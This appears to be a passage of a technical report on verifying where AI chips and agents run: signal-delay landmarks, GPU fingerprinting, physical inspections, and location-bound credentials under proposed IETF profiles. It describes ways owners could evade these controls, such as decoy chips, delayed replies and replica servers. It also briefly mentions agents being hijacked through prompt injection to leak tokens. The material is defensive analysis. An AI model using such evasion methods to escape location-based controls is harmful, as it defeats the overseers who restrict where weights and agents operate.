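Customers buy confidential computing so that they have to trust the cloud company less, but these schemes require them to trust its inventory, certificates and guards. Flashbots replies that every customer already has to trust whoever holds the machine, because Intel's and AMD's threat models exclude physical attacks. An endorsement at least identifies that party, so a customer can decide whether to rely on it.

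This reply is convincing within limits. Customers also have to trust the cloud company with less than in ordinary cloud computing, since the protection allows for the company's software being hostile. A customer who has never dealt with the company gains the most. For example, the developer of the Frankfurt model could refuse to release the model's key to any server without an endorsement from an approved operator. This would stop a thief who buys a server, extracts its signing key and claims to be running the approved loader.

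The schemes are much less useful against the operator itself. *Proof of Cloud* argues that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking its own hardware. That is plausible for a physical attack on a customer's server. It is less persuasive for a quiet move to a cheaper building, which is an ordinary business operation and leaves little evidence. Reputation also doesn't help much when a government demands access, because the company may have to comply and may not be allowed to tell anyone.

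Endorsements also don't stop attacks that need only the host's software. In the Fabricked attack on AMD processors, a hostile host could forge reports on a genuine server. If that server were on a register, the forged report would carry an approved chip number and pass. DCEA's measurement of the hypervisor is meant to make such interference harder, but the current design doesn't work with AMD's processors.

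### What the Frankfurt bank could use

The bank's two servers have AMD processors, which rules out most of the options. POE and Google's check are for Intel machines. DCEA needs registers that record software loaded after launch, and AMD's SEV-SNP doesn't have them, although Flashbots thinks developers could approximate them. Only the alliance's server accepts AMD reports. All four schemes identify the server but not its GPUs, so the bank would still need to link the processor's report cryptographically to the reports from the sixteen GPUs.

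The bank would gain little from the alliance's register if its own staff had already compiled a list of chip keys in the data centre, since both record an inspection on a particular day. The register would be more useful to the bank's customers and the model's developer, who have never visited Frankfurt.

If the bank replaced the servers with Intel ones, it could ask the cloud company for a short-lived POE, renewed every month, and a separate signed statement of the building's address. A false statement would give the bank written evidence of a breach of contract, which may deter a company that cares about its customers from lying. The bank could also send someone unannounced to check the serial numbers.

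None of this helps much if the bank buys the servers and the model's developer wants proof that they stay in Frankfurt. The bank would then sign the endorsement itself, which would prove only that it owns the machines, as the developer already knows. *Proof of Cloud* suggests that an outside authority could certify hardware on a customer's premises, using tamper-evident enclosures and intrusion-detector records. The developer would then rely on that authority instead of the bank. To check the location between inspections without relying on anybody's records, the developer would need a physical measurement, such as the time a signal takes to reach the chip and return.

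## Estimating a chip's location from signal delay

Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a message quickly must be near the computer that sent it. That computer, called a landmark server, is at a known location and times the chip's reply. The developer of the Frankfurt model could use this method to check where the bank's own servers are without relying on the bank's inventory or signature.

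### Satellite positions and internet addresses

An AI server can't prove its location with the satellite positioning that phones use. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares ways to locate a chip and puts the accuracy of GPS at about 3 to 100 metres in most cases. But civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and an ordinary receiver can't tell a satellite from a nearby transmitter that imitates one. One group of researchers built such a transmitter for about $200. Encrypted satellite signals are mostly for military use, and receivers that resist false signals usually need extra antennas or sensors, which would be hard to fit on an AI chip. Data centres are also full of metal and electrical interference, which can block the real signal.

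Internet addresses are also unreliable evidence of a chip's location. Public records link many addresses to places, but a virtual private network can make a server's traffic appear to come from another country. A chip with an antenna could detect phone masts and Wi-Fi stations, which would locate it to within 50 to 500 metres in a city, but one researcher defeated a method of this kind for less than $120.

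IAPS thinks these methods may be enough for a company that is very worried about being caught, as a regulated bank could well be. It doesn't recommend relying on them alone for AI chips, because some owners have much stronger reasons to cheat.

### The distance bound

Suppose a landmark in Frankfurt sends a message to one of the bank's GPUs and receives the reply 1.5 milliseconds later. The GPU needs at least 0.5 milliseconds to prepare its answer, which leaves 1 millisecond for the journey there and back. The rule for the greatest possible distance is:

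distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

Dividing by two is safe even if the message and the reply take different routes. Neither route can be shorter than the straight line between the two machines, so together they are at least twice as long as that line.

Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in optical fibre. The GPU is therefore within 150 kilometres of the landmark assuming the vacuum speed, or within 100 kilometres assuming the fibre speed. The difference could matter to the bank's regulator, because a circle with a 100-kilometre radius around Frankfurt lies entirely in Germany, while one with a 150-kilometre radius reaches a corner of France.

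The vacuum figure is safer, since no signal can travel faster. The fibre figure is only right for messages sent through fibre, and radio signals travel through air at almost the vacuum speed. But the vacuum figure gives a wider circle, which makes it harder for honest owners to prove where their chips are. After some trials with real network delays, IAPS guessed that honest chips might fail such a test more than half the time.

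The verifier should also subtract only the shortest processing time possible for any chip, because subtracting too much makes the circle too small. An error of one millisecond changes the limit by 100 kilometres in fibre. A full attestation report is therefore a poor choice for the timed reply. If the 0.55 seconds that a physical TPM took in the DCEA tests varied by 1%, the limit would be uncertain by 550 kilometres. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a faster arrangement, in which a security layer on the chip signs the message and returns it as soon as possible.

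A slow reply doesn't show whether the chip is far away or nearby on a congested network. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so at the speed of signals in fibre, a round trip of over 200 milliseconds is consistent with the chip being anywhere. Congestion can only add delay, so a verifier can repeat the test and use the shortest time.

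### Several landmark servers

If the developer had no landmark in Frankfurt, it could use three others, in Cologne, Stuttgart and Nuremberg. Suppose the signals take 2.0, 2.0 and 2.2 milliseconds to travel there and back, after subtracting the processing time. At the fibre speed, the GPU must be within 200 kilometres of Cologne, 200 of Stuttgart and 220 of Nuremberg. The vacuum limits are 300, 300 and 330 kilometres. The GPU has to be inside all three circles at once, which rules out some places that a single landmark would allow:

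| Possible location | From Cologne | From Stuttgart | From Nuremberg | Fibre speed | Vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | 150 km | 150 km | 190 km | Possible | Possible |
| Mannheim | 190 km | 90 km | 190 km | Possible | Possible |
| Strasbourg | 270 km | 110 km | 260 km | Ruled out | Possible |
| Luxembourg | 160 km | 240 km | 360 km | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Zurich | 410 km | 160 km | 300 km | Ruled out | Ruled out |

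Zurich is close enough to Stuttgart to pass that landmark's test, and when distances are calculated using the speed of light in a vacuum, only the Cologne measurement rules it out. None of the measurements can distinguish Frankfurt from Mannheim, about 70 kilometres away. The developer could therefore tell that the GPU had not gone to Switzerland, but not whether it was still in the approved building.

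The circles are larger than they need to be because network traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS traced one message from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki. It travelled 11,050 kilometres, although the two cities are about 7,500 kilometres apart.

### How precise the estimates are

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* tests the timing method on rented machines, using public landmarks. Each test also includes 11 decoy locations to see whether the timings can rule them out.

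| Machine | Landmarks used | Tightest single limit | Decoys ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented machine said to be in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | 9 of 11 |
| NVIDIA V100 | 167 | 298 km | 11 of 11 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 168 | 79 km | 11 of 11 |

All three calculations used the fibre speed. The combined timings put the B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and the V100 within 270 kilometres. Most of the difference came from the distance to the nearest landmark. With the sparse set of 30 landmarks, the timings ruled out Sydney, Tokyo and New York but not Reykjavik, so they showed only roughly which continent the machine was on.

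A 169th landmark also answered in the B200 test, but the researchers discarded it because its reply was impossibly fast for its registered position, which was probably wrong. A landmark with a false registered position can mislead a verifier as badly as a dishonest chip can. The researchers could spot this one because its measurement conflicted with those from so many other landmarks.

Published estimates of accuracy vary widely for the same reason. IAPS gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 kilometres and cites recent work with a median error under 10 kilometres where landmarks were plentiful and well placed. A separate document also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, informed by interviews with seven academics, cites a median error under 100 kilometres. These figures describe a best guess at the chip's position, which may use typical network delays as well as the speed of light.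 Most of the methods IAPS surveyed come from research on cloud companies that move data to save money, and assume a cheat less determined than a chip smuggler.

The precision the verifier needs depends on the rule. A limit of several thousand kilometres is enough to show that a chip in Frankfurt is not in China. IAPS expects that a few landmarks would cover Western Europe for this purpose, while much of East Asia would need one for each major city or metropolitan area. Locations near a border are harder to verify. Gdansk in Poland, for example, is only about 100 kilometres from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad.

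*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a landmark very close to the chip can give a much more precise estimate. If the developer put one in the Frankfurt data centre, a signal that travelled through fibre from the landmark to the chip and back in 10 microseconds would show that the chip was at most 1 kilometre away. The processing time would have to be predictable to within a few microseconds, and somebody would have to make sure that the landmark stayed where it was. If the bank controlled the room, it could move the landmark, so the measurement would not be much better evidence than the bank's own statement of where the chip is.

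The same paper suggests a more private version, in which the chip measures the signal delay to each landmark, works out its own position, and reveals only that it is in an allowed area. This would suit a bank that doesn't want to publish where its servers are, but the verifier would have to trust the chip's calculation.

### The reply has to come from the right chip

The signal delay gives a maximum distance to whichever machine replied, so the owner could send the GPUs abroad and leave a decoy in Frankfurt to reply for them. To prevent this, the GPU uses its private key to sign a nonce from the landmark. Each of the sixteen GPUs has to reply separately, since a reply from one doesn't show where the other fifteen are.

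The location check depends on keeping that key secret, and the owner of a smuggled chip could try to extract it in a laboratory. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that better physical protection for the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than those on existing chips.

The timed reply also has to depend on the GPU. In the B200 test, the landmarks timed replies from an open network port on the server, and the researchers examined the GPU with a separate program. They then hashed both results together into one record. The hash shows that nobody changed the record later, but the timing is evidence about the server's network connection, not the GPU.

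### Fingerprinting GPUs

Manufacturing leaves small physical differences even between chips of the same model. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying GPUs by these differences instead of by a stored key, which could be stolen.

Before a GPU goes on sale, someone runs a test program on it many times, starting each run from a different random number, called a seed, and registers the results. After the sale, a landmark sends the GPU one of those seeds. The GPU runs the program and returns its result, and the verifier checks whether the result matches the registered one and arrived in time. The verifier uses each seed only once, like a nonce.

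The program makes different parts of the GPU race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip and serves as the fingerprint. The seed determines which threads take part and how long each waits, so a new seed produces a new fingerprint.

Tee and Happel rented 24 NVIDIA H200 GPUs and ran the program on each GPU ten times with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and seed, they registered eight runs and treated the other two as later checks. They then looked for the registered fingerprint closest to each check.

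| Runs used for a check | Correct identification | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Two, keeping the better match | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

This result is promising for chips of the same model, but the test was easy. Every GPU was in the register, so the program only had to pick the right one out of 24. A real verifier would also have to reject chips it had never seen. To do that, it would need to decide how close a match has to be, and fingerprints from the same GPU occasionally differed a lot. At an error rate of 1.2%, one round of checks on 100,000 GPUs would produce 1,200 wrong results. Tee and Happel expect that a larger register would need more fingerprints from each chip to stay accurate.

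They also leave open whether a fingerprint stays the same as a GPU ages, heats up, loses power or travels by lorry. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* reports that a different kind of fingerprint, based on how long each part of a GPU takes to reach its memory, barely changed on one GPU during six hours at full load. This is somewhat encouraging, but the test compared chips of different models, which are easier to tell apart than chips of the same model, and six hours is a small part of a GPU's working life.

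Timing noise is a more serious problem for location checks. The processing time includes the program's running time, which is very long compared with the signal's journey. A 1% variation in a 2.9-second run is 29 milliseconds, which makes the distance uncertain by 2,900 kilometres in fibre. To place a GPU within 100 kilometres, the verifier would have to know the running time to within a millisecond, or about one part in 2,900. Tee and Happel tested how well the fingerprints match but did not test how steady the running time is. They also warn that an owner who found a way to run the program faster could use the time saved to hide a greater distance.

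The scheme would fail if somebody could calculate a GPU's fingerprint without having the GPU. Tee and Happel think only repeated attempts to break the program could show whether this is possible, preferably with help from people who know how the chips work inside. They suggest developing many different test programs and keeping some secret until they are needed. For now, fingerprints would work better as a second check alongside a signed reply than as a replacement for it.

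### What a landmark network would cost

The equipment is cheap by the AI industry's standards. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and that the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The landmark figure is based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In 2024, IAPS gave a lower estimate of less than $1 million to set up and maintain a system for several years.

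Most of this cost doesn't depend on the number of chips. The landmarks would cost $25 to $125 per GPU each year if they checked 100,000 GPUs, and $2.50 to $12.50 if they checked a million.

Estimates of how long it would take to introduce this method have fallen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated it as highly feasible but relatively imprecise, and estimated that it would take two to four years. In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald included it among the methods that regulators could introduce in about one year. They mention a rudimentary prototype on H100 chips. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require location checks on exported chips. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, NVIDIA has begun to require newer cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence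 software, which uses signal delay among other evidence.

### The CSET report

In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published the most thorough assessment, *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen. The report examines whether location checks would help the US government stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China and other places where exports are restricted. By one estimate, smugglers took over 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

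The researchers compared five kinds of method: physical inspections, inspections by post, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes satellite, network and delay-based methods. They judged each by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and the delay-based method met all four criteria, Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (October 2026). The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

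The team then compared the cost of the two methods that passed, physical inspections and delay checks, in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks in any of them. This is strong evidence about cost, but it depends on the simulation's assumptions, and nobody knows how many chips smugglers divert. CSET also expects the advantage of delay checks to grow as companies install more chips.

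CSET concludes that the government could introduce delay checks at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It says the checks would give investigators leads by flagging chips outside their intended locations, and would make smuggling more expensive because smugglers would have to pay to get round them. Feldgoise told Tavenner that this might deter some smuggling but that nobody can know how much. The aim is to find and break up large smuggling rings, since no system could stop every diversion.

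The report also says that the method has "significant shortcomings" that limit its effectiveness and overall value. CSET thinks these have received too little attention and wants policymakers to weigh them before deciding whether to require the checks at all. Its support for the method is therefore weaker than the cost comparison might suggest. Delay checks came out ahead of the alternatives, but they may still miss a lot.

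If the government does go ahead, CSET recommends that it:

- let companies choose their own method at first, so that industry can test several, and decide after a trial period whether to require a particular one;
- make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be and checking that it is there, even if the chip changes hands several times;
- have a certified third party run the landmarks and the servers that collect reports, to avoid conflicts of interest;
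- use physical inspections to follow up leads.

The third recommendation conflicts with Avellar and Grunewald's plan, in which chipmakers such as NVIDIA and AMD would set up the landmarks. Chipmakers know their products best and could start sooner. But a chipmaker earns money from every sale, including sales to resellers who later turn out to be smugglers, so the third party CSET recommends would be more credible.

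### Slow replies, fast links and silence

An owner can delay a chip's replies on purpose. This never makes the chip look closer than the distance bound allows, but it enlarges the area where the chip might be. It can also mislead a system that estimates the chip's position from typical delays. IAPS suggests a firm time limit, so that a late reply counts as a failure to verify the chip's location. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* adds that an unusually large possible area is suspicious in itself. These checks cause more false alarms, because network congestion also slows replies from chips whose owners are honest.

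Private network links cause the opposite problem because they can be faster than the ordinary internet. A system that assumes ordinary delays may then estimate that a chip is closer than it is. A limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum avoids this error but produces a larger circle. Selective changes to the delays are harder to deal with, and IAPS doubts that even advanced methods could always locate a chip whose owner is determined and well equipped.

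The landmarks are ordinary servers, and an intruder who took one over could make it report false times. Placing more landmarks near the chips improves accuracy but gives the operator more machines to protect, some possibly in countries whose governments want the system to fail. A central register of where each chip belongs would help, because a false location would then have to match the registered one, not just fall outside a forbidden country.

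Chips that are switched off can't respond. Avellar and Grunewald warn that the method can't locate chips while they are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when many smugglers have them. Some data centres also keep their machines off the internet for security. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, proposes periodic on-site audits for these machines. A chip that doesn't respond may therefore have been smuggled, but it may also be broken, in storage or in an offline data centre.

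Semiconductor Engineering describes an alternative that doesn't need outside landmarks, in which chips check that their usual neighbours are still present. This could reveal that somebody had removed one GPU from a server in Frankfurt, but it would be less useful if they moved the whole rack.

### Physical inspection

An inspector can establish something that no distant landmark can, namely that a particular chip is in a particular room. Avellar and Grunewald compare six ways of checking where chips are:

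| Method | Effectiveness, as Avellar and Grunewald rate it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | High | Blind to chips in transit, in storage or offline |
| On-site inspection | High | Expensive, and the owner may stage what inspectors see |
| Return of randomly chosen chips | High | Needs secure storage and trained staff near the owner |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Staged or AI-generated video |
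| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Staged or AI-generated video |
| Export documents | Low | Forged papers and hidden ownership |

Inspectors usually compare serial numbers on a sample of the equipment with the owner's records, but this check can be fooled. In a 2026 indictment, for example, US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to the indictment, the scheme replaced the servers with non-working replicas that had the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check the identity of the people they meet, look for altered stickers and make sure the machines work. Having a chip sign a fresh message while the inspector watches would be stronger evidence than a sticker,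 though it takes longer.

The random return of chips avoids the need to travel. The owner is asked to send a particular chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office within perhaps 24 to 48 hours. A chip already smuggled abroad would be unlikely to arrive in time. Avellar and Grunewald think the disruption would be small because data centres already replace faulty GPUs, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one group of 1,056.

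CSET is more critical of posted chips and video, both of which failed its security test. The disagreement is partly about purpose, because Avellar and Grunewald accept a method that can be evaded if it makes evasion more expensive, and they want regulators to use several methods together. Under their approach, delay checks would run all the time, and an odd result would lead to a video check or a visit. This would limit use of the most expensive method, which matters because the US export-control agency has a small budget for the number of chips it must track.

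The developer of the Frankfurt model could do the same on a smaller scale. It could require each GPU to respond to a nearby landmark every ten minutes, and send an inspector if one stopped responding for long enough to have been driven across the border. The inspector could watch all sixteen GPUs sign a fresh nonce in the approved room before the key service released the weights again.

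## Credentials that work only from an approved machine or place

A landmark server or an inspector may detect that a GPU has left Frankfurt, but somebody still has to act on that. The model's developer can withhold the decryption key, and the services the agent uses can reject its requests. If the payment-records system accepts the agent's credentials only from the approved servers, a copy in another country can still write text and make plans, but it can't read the records.

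A copy can still use every service that doesn't make this check, and the check doesn't hinder a thief who wants the weights for some other purpose. The protection also depends on who runs the service. The Frankfurt bank can use location-bound credentials to protect its records from a dishonest cloud company, but the model's developer can't use them to keep the bank's own servers in Frankfurt, because the bank could set its payment system to accept the agent from anywhere.

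### Bearer tokens

A bearer token is a credential that works for anyone who holds a copy of it. API keys are usually bearer tokens, and so are many of the temporary access tokens that services issue under OAuth 2.0, a common standard for giving programs limited access to an account. An agent sends the token with each request, and the service checks only that the token is valid. A token can leak through a log file or an insecure tool, or the agent can reveal it by following a planted instruction.

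A thief can take a token from a server in one country and use it in another. Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues (2026) call this problem "identity portability" in *Transitive Attestation for Sovereign Workloads*. When the law requires a program to run in one country, they regard any credential that works outside that country as a failure of the border. They think AI agents make the problem worse because attackers can hijack agents through prompt injection and agents may move quickly between clouds.

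### Credentials that need a private key

A proof-of-possession credential works only with a private key, which the agent uses but never sends. Two internet standards add this protection to OAuth tokens.

RFC 8705, from 2020, describes how to tie a token to a certificate. The agent presents its certificate when it requests a token, and the issuing server writes a hash of the certificate into the token. When the agent later connects to the payment system, it presents the certificate again and proves that it has the matching private key. The payment system then compares the certificate's hash with the one in the token. A load balancer that decrypts the traffic interferes with this check, as it does with attestation reports.

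RFC 9449 (2023) puts the proof in the request instead of the connection. The agent signs a short statement for each request, with the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The token contains a hash of the agent's public key, so the service can check that the right key signed the statement. The service can also require the statement to include a nonce, a value the service supplies. The signature doesn't cover the body of the request, so the encrypted connection still has to protect it.

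Both standards make a stolen token useless without the key, but neither specifies where the agent must keep the key. If the key is in an ordinary file, a thief can copy that file too. A TPM can create the key and sign with it without releasing it.

| What the thief takes | What the thief can do from another machine |
|---|---|
| A bearer token | Everything the token allows, until it expires or somebody revokes it |
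| A certificate-bound token, without the key | Nothing |
| A token and one signed request | At most repeat that kind of request to the same address for a short time, if the service doesn't check for reuse |
| Either kind of token and a key kept in a file | Everything the token allows, until it expires or somebody revokes it |
| A token and every file on a server whose TPM holds the key | Nothing |
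| The whole server, including its TPM | Everything the token allows, until it expires or somebody revokes it |

The table is accurate only if the TPM works as intended, and the flaws in its shared reference code show that it may not. A TPM also can't check whether the program requesting a signature is malicious, so an intruder who stays on the Frankfurt server can use the key without taking it.

### Workload identity

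The agent also needs a way to get its key and certificate. If an administrator pastes them into a configuration file, they are easy to copy and may stay valid for years. Workload identity systems instead give each running program its own short-lived credential. A small program on the same server checks which program is requesting a credential and obtains one for it. Engineers call this small program a workload identity agent, although it contains no language model. The open-source system SPIRE includes one.

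*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026) proposes using workload identity and OAuth for AI agents instead of inventing new protocols. But identity alone is not enough for the Frankfurt bank. Reddy and Ritz (2026) distinguish between who is calling a service and whether the service can trust the caller. A program with a genuine identity can still be running on a compromised server or in the wrong country.

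### The geofencing profile

A geofence is a boundary on a map that a system uses to decide what to allow. In *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (2026), Krishnan, Smith and colleagues define the Verifiable Geofencing Attestation Profile, or V-GAP, which makes a program's credentials depend on the state and location of its server. The engineers work at JPMorgan Chase, Intel, Telefonica, Oracle and the network company Aryaka. One use they list is for AI agents, which could get access to sensitive data only if their server proved that its software was sound and that it was inside an approved zone. They cite a 2018 rule from India's central bank requiring payment companies to store their payment data only in India.

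V-GAP is a proposal, not a standard. It was published as an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Each version of a draft expires after six months at most, and the March 2026 version of V-GAP has expired. In June, Krishnan, Smith and colleagues replaced it with *Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile* (2026), which keeps much the same design under a new name, V-PEA. They had asked the IETF's attestation working group to adopt the proposal in March, but the June version was still an individual draft, due to expire on 15 December 2026. The IETF's *RATS Agenda* (2026) lists it for ten minutes at a meeting in July.

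The design's three layers tie the AI agent to the identity agent on its server, the identity agent to a measured server, and the server to an approved zone.

### From the AI agent to the identity agent

The companion draft on transitive attestation covers the first layer. When the Frankfurt agent connects to the payment system, it proves its identity with a certificate in the usual way. The payment system then sends a nonce. The agent writes a statement containing the nonce, the time and a hash of a value unique to this connection. It passes the statement to the identity agent through a channel that works only between programs on the same computer. The identity agent checks which program is asking and signs the statement, and the payment system then checks the signature.

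If the agent signs its requests as RFC 9449 describes, the statement contains a hash of the agent's public key instead of the connection value. In both versions, a thief who copies the agent's key to another computer can't produce the second signature, because the identity agent on that computer has a different key or none.

Krishnan and colleagues argue that an attacker can't generate a valid proof without compromising the identity agent. This is true of an attacker who has only stolen credentials, but an intruder who controls the AI agent on its own server can still request signatures there. Nothing about those requests would cause the identity agent to reject them.

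The companion draft leaves the security of the identity agent to the second layer. If the identity agent is ordinary software with its key in a file, someone could copy the agent and key along with everything else. The first layer would then show only that two programs are on the same computer, not which computer it is.

### From the identity agent to the server

The second layer uses the server's TPM. Before issuing or renewing a credential, the issuer sends a nonce, and the server assembles a bundle of evidence about its software and location. The TPM signs its record of the start-up measurements together with a hash of the rest of the bundle:

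signed hash = H(TPM public key, sensor identity, location hash, privacy setting, nonce, time, measurement of the identity agent)

The verifier recomputes the hash from the bundle it receives. If someone has replaced one item, such as the location, the result won't match what the TPM signed, so a dishonest operator can't combine an old location with a new report on the software. The verifier also checks the measurements as usual and rejects a bundle whose timestamp is too old. According to Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, in *IETF 125 — RATS WG Presentation*, the issuer grants the credential only if both the software and the location pass.

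The nonces can also be chained, so that each one depends on a hash of all the earlier bundles. An auditor could then detect a missing or reordered bundle, so a server that stopped reporting for an afternoon would leave a gap in the record. Chaining was standard in the March version but is optional in the June one.

The measurement in the bundle covers the identity agent's program file, not the AI agent or its weights, so the bundle wouldn't reveal the earlier overnight swap of the Frankfurt model's weights. The bundle also has no field for GPUs, so the bank would still need the eighteen attestation reports from its processors and GPUs.

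### From the server to the zone

The third layer requires a location sensor on the server, such as a satellite receiver or a mobile modem. The TPM signs a hash of the sensor's reading along with the rest of the bundle.

The signature proves that the reading came from this server, not that it is correct. Krishnan and colleagues state that a TPM will also sign false sensor data. They assume somebody has checked the sensor separately, for example through a hardware inventory or supply-chain records. That assumption is reasonable if the bank trusts whoever installed the server, but weak if the server's owner is the adversary.

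They suggest four levels of trust in a location:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Low | One satellite reading without authentication |
| Medium | Readings from several satellite systems with checks for odd jumps, or a mobile operator's location alone |
| High | Authenticated satellite signals, or medium-level satellite evidence plus the mobile operator |
| Highest | Authenticated satellite signals, the mobile operator, and checks for odd jumps |

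The authenticated signals include those of Galileo, the European satellite system, which can sign its navigation messages. Satellite and mobile signals reach the server by different routes, so faking both at once is harder than faking one.

The mobile operator can optionally sign a statement of where its network places the modem, preferably worked out from the network's own equipment rather than the modem's reports. The signature covers only the location data, so by itself it doesn't show which server was there or when. The March version calls this statement an endorsement, but the June version treats it as one more piece of evidence, because the operator knows nothing about the server. Krishnan and colleagues warn that a hacked or coerced operator could sign a false location, and advise against relying on the operator alone.

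Many data centres would struggle to reach the higher levels because the building can block satellite signals. The profile suggests that a few well-placed servers could act as anchors for the rest, perhaps using signal timing to show that the others are nearby, but it leaves the details to later documents. Under the profile, the location of a rented cloud server would come from the cloud company's own statement of its zone or region, so the Frankfurt bank would have a cryptographically signed record of the company's claim. The public test version of the software can also fall back on a location that someone has typed into a configuration file.

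### Hiding the coordinates

Some owners want to prove that a machine is in the right country without revealing its exact location. The profile lets them use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The server proves to the verifier that its coordinates lie inside the approved boundary. The bundle contains a hash of the proof, and the verifier downloads the full proof from a separate address.

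A rounding error in the program that defines the boundary could let the server prove that it was inside the zone when it was just outside, so the profile requires an independent audit of the program. A false location reading that falls inside the zone would also produce a valid proof.

Krishnan and colleagues recommend zero-knowledge proofs mainly for phones and other personal devices. They think a server in a known data centre can report plain coordinates without the extra calculation. The Frankfurt bank already knows the building's address, so it would gain little from hiding the coordinates.

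Neither coordinates nor a proof establishes which country's law applies. Someone has to maintain a map that connects boundaries to legal jurisdictions, and the profile leaves this for future work. *Geographic Attestation Results* (Richardson, 2026) defines a format for the verifier's conclusion, with fields for country, region, city, room, cabinet and position in the rack. The draft also describes how a human auditor with a smartphone or tablet could create a signed statement of where a machine is. It doesn't specify which evidence is good enough. On the working group's mailing list, Richardson wrote in May 2026 that "the IETF isn't going to debate or endorse the evaluation mechanisms". If that view prevails, the bank could use a future standard to read a location result but not to judge whether to believe it.

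### How long access survives a move

Suppose one of the Frankfurt bank's servers passes its software and location checks at noon and receives a credential that expires at 1 p.m. At 12:05 somebody copies all the server's files to a computer in another country. If the credential is a bearer token, the copy has access to the payment records for another 55 minutes, but if using the credential requires a private key held in the server's TPM, the copy has no access.

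Suppose somebody unplugs the server at 12:05 and drives it to another building in the region, where it restarts at 12:35. The TPM has travelled with it, so the old credential works for another 25 minutes. The first layer doesn't prevent this, because the identity agent has moved too and will still sign a statement that the AI agent is on the same computer. At the next renewal, the location check should fail. If the drive had taken more than an hour, the credential would have expired on the way.

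These figures assume that the issuer makes a new location check each time. The companion draft allows quicker renewals that reuse a stored result, and Richardson says that a location result could stay valid for anything from seconds, for a satellite reading on a phone, to months, for a human audit of a data centre. The real limit is therefore:

longest access after a location check = greatest age of location evidence the issuer accepts + lifetime of the credential

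With a one-hour credential, the choice of evidence makes an enormous difference:

| Location evidence | Greatest age accepted | Longest access after the check |
|---|---|---|
| New reading for each renewal | 5 minutes | 1 hour 5 minutes |
| Stored result, updated daily | 24 hours | 25 hours |
| Human audit | 90 days | 90 days and 1 hour |

The ages in the table are only examples, since the profile lets whoever runs the verifier choose them. A bank that advertised one-hour credentials but relied on a quarterly audit could keep admitting a moved server for three months. Shortening the credentials to five minutes would barely reduce that time.

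The payment system also has to enforce the expiry time. Many services check a certificate only when a connection opens, so a connection that stays open can outlast the certificate. If the bank learns of a move before the certificate expires, it can revoke the credential, but this works only with services that check for revocations.

### Working without a connection

Some servers, such as those in a factory or on a ship, can't reach the issuer every hour and may lose their connection for days. The verifier can grant them a lease, which makes their credentials valid for longer. A local verifier should stop renewing credentials if it detects tampering. When a server reconnects, it has to pass all the current checks before it receives any valuable secrets.

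If someone moved a server on the first day of a one-week lease, it could keep its access for the other six days unless the local verifier detected the move. If the site's owner is the adversary, the verifier needs as much protection as the server, because it is in the owner's building. The bank could limit the damage by making local credentials work only for local services, as the profile recommends. The Frankfurt servers are in a well-connected data centre, so the bank has little reason to accept a long lease there.

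### When an honest agent fails the check

Short-lived credentials have the same drawback as short key leases, because an outage at the issuer stops even agents that haven't left their approved machine or location once their credentials expire. If the Frankfurt servers renew their one-hour credentials every 30 minutes, they have between 30 and 60 minutes of access left when the issuer goes down.

An honest server can fail in many other ways. Someone nearby might jam the satellite signals, or the mobile network might go down. The server's clock might drift, making its timestamps look too old. An administrator might forget to approve the new measurement after an update to the identity agent. If the bundle uses a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier must also reject it when the proof can't be downloaded. In March, Krishnan and colleagues listed the practical problem of handling a restart of the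 identity agent without restarting the whole server as unresolved.

Services can also cause failures. The issuer can put the location result in a certificate and mark that result as critical, so any service that can't process it must reject the certificate. This prevents older services from ignoring the location rule, but it also locks out legitimate agents until someone updates those services. V-GAP made the marking compulsory, while the June version only recommends it.

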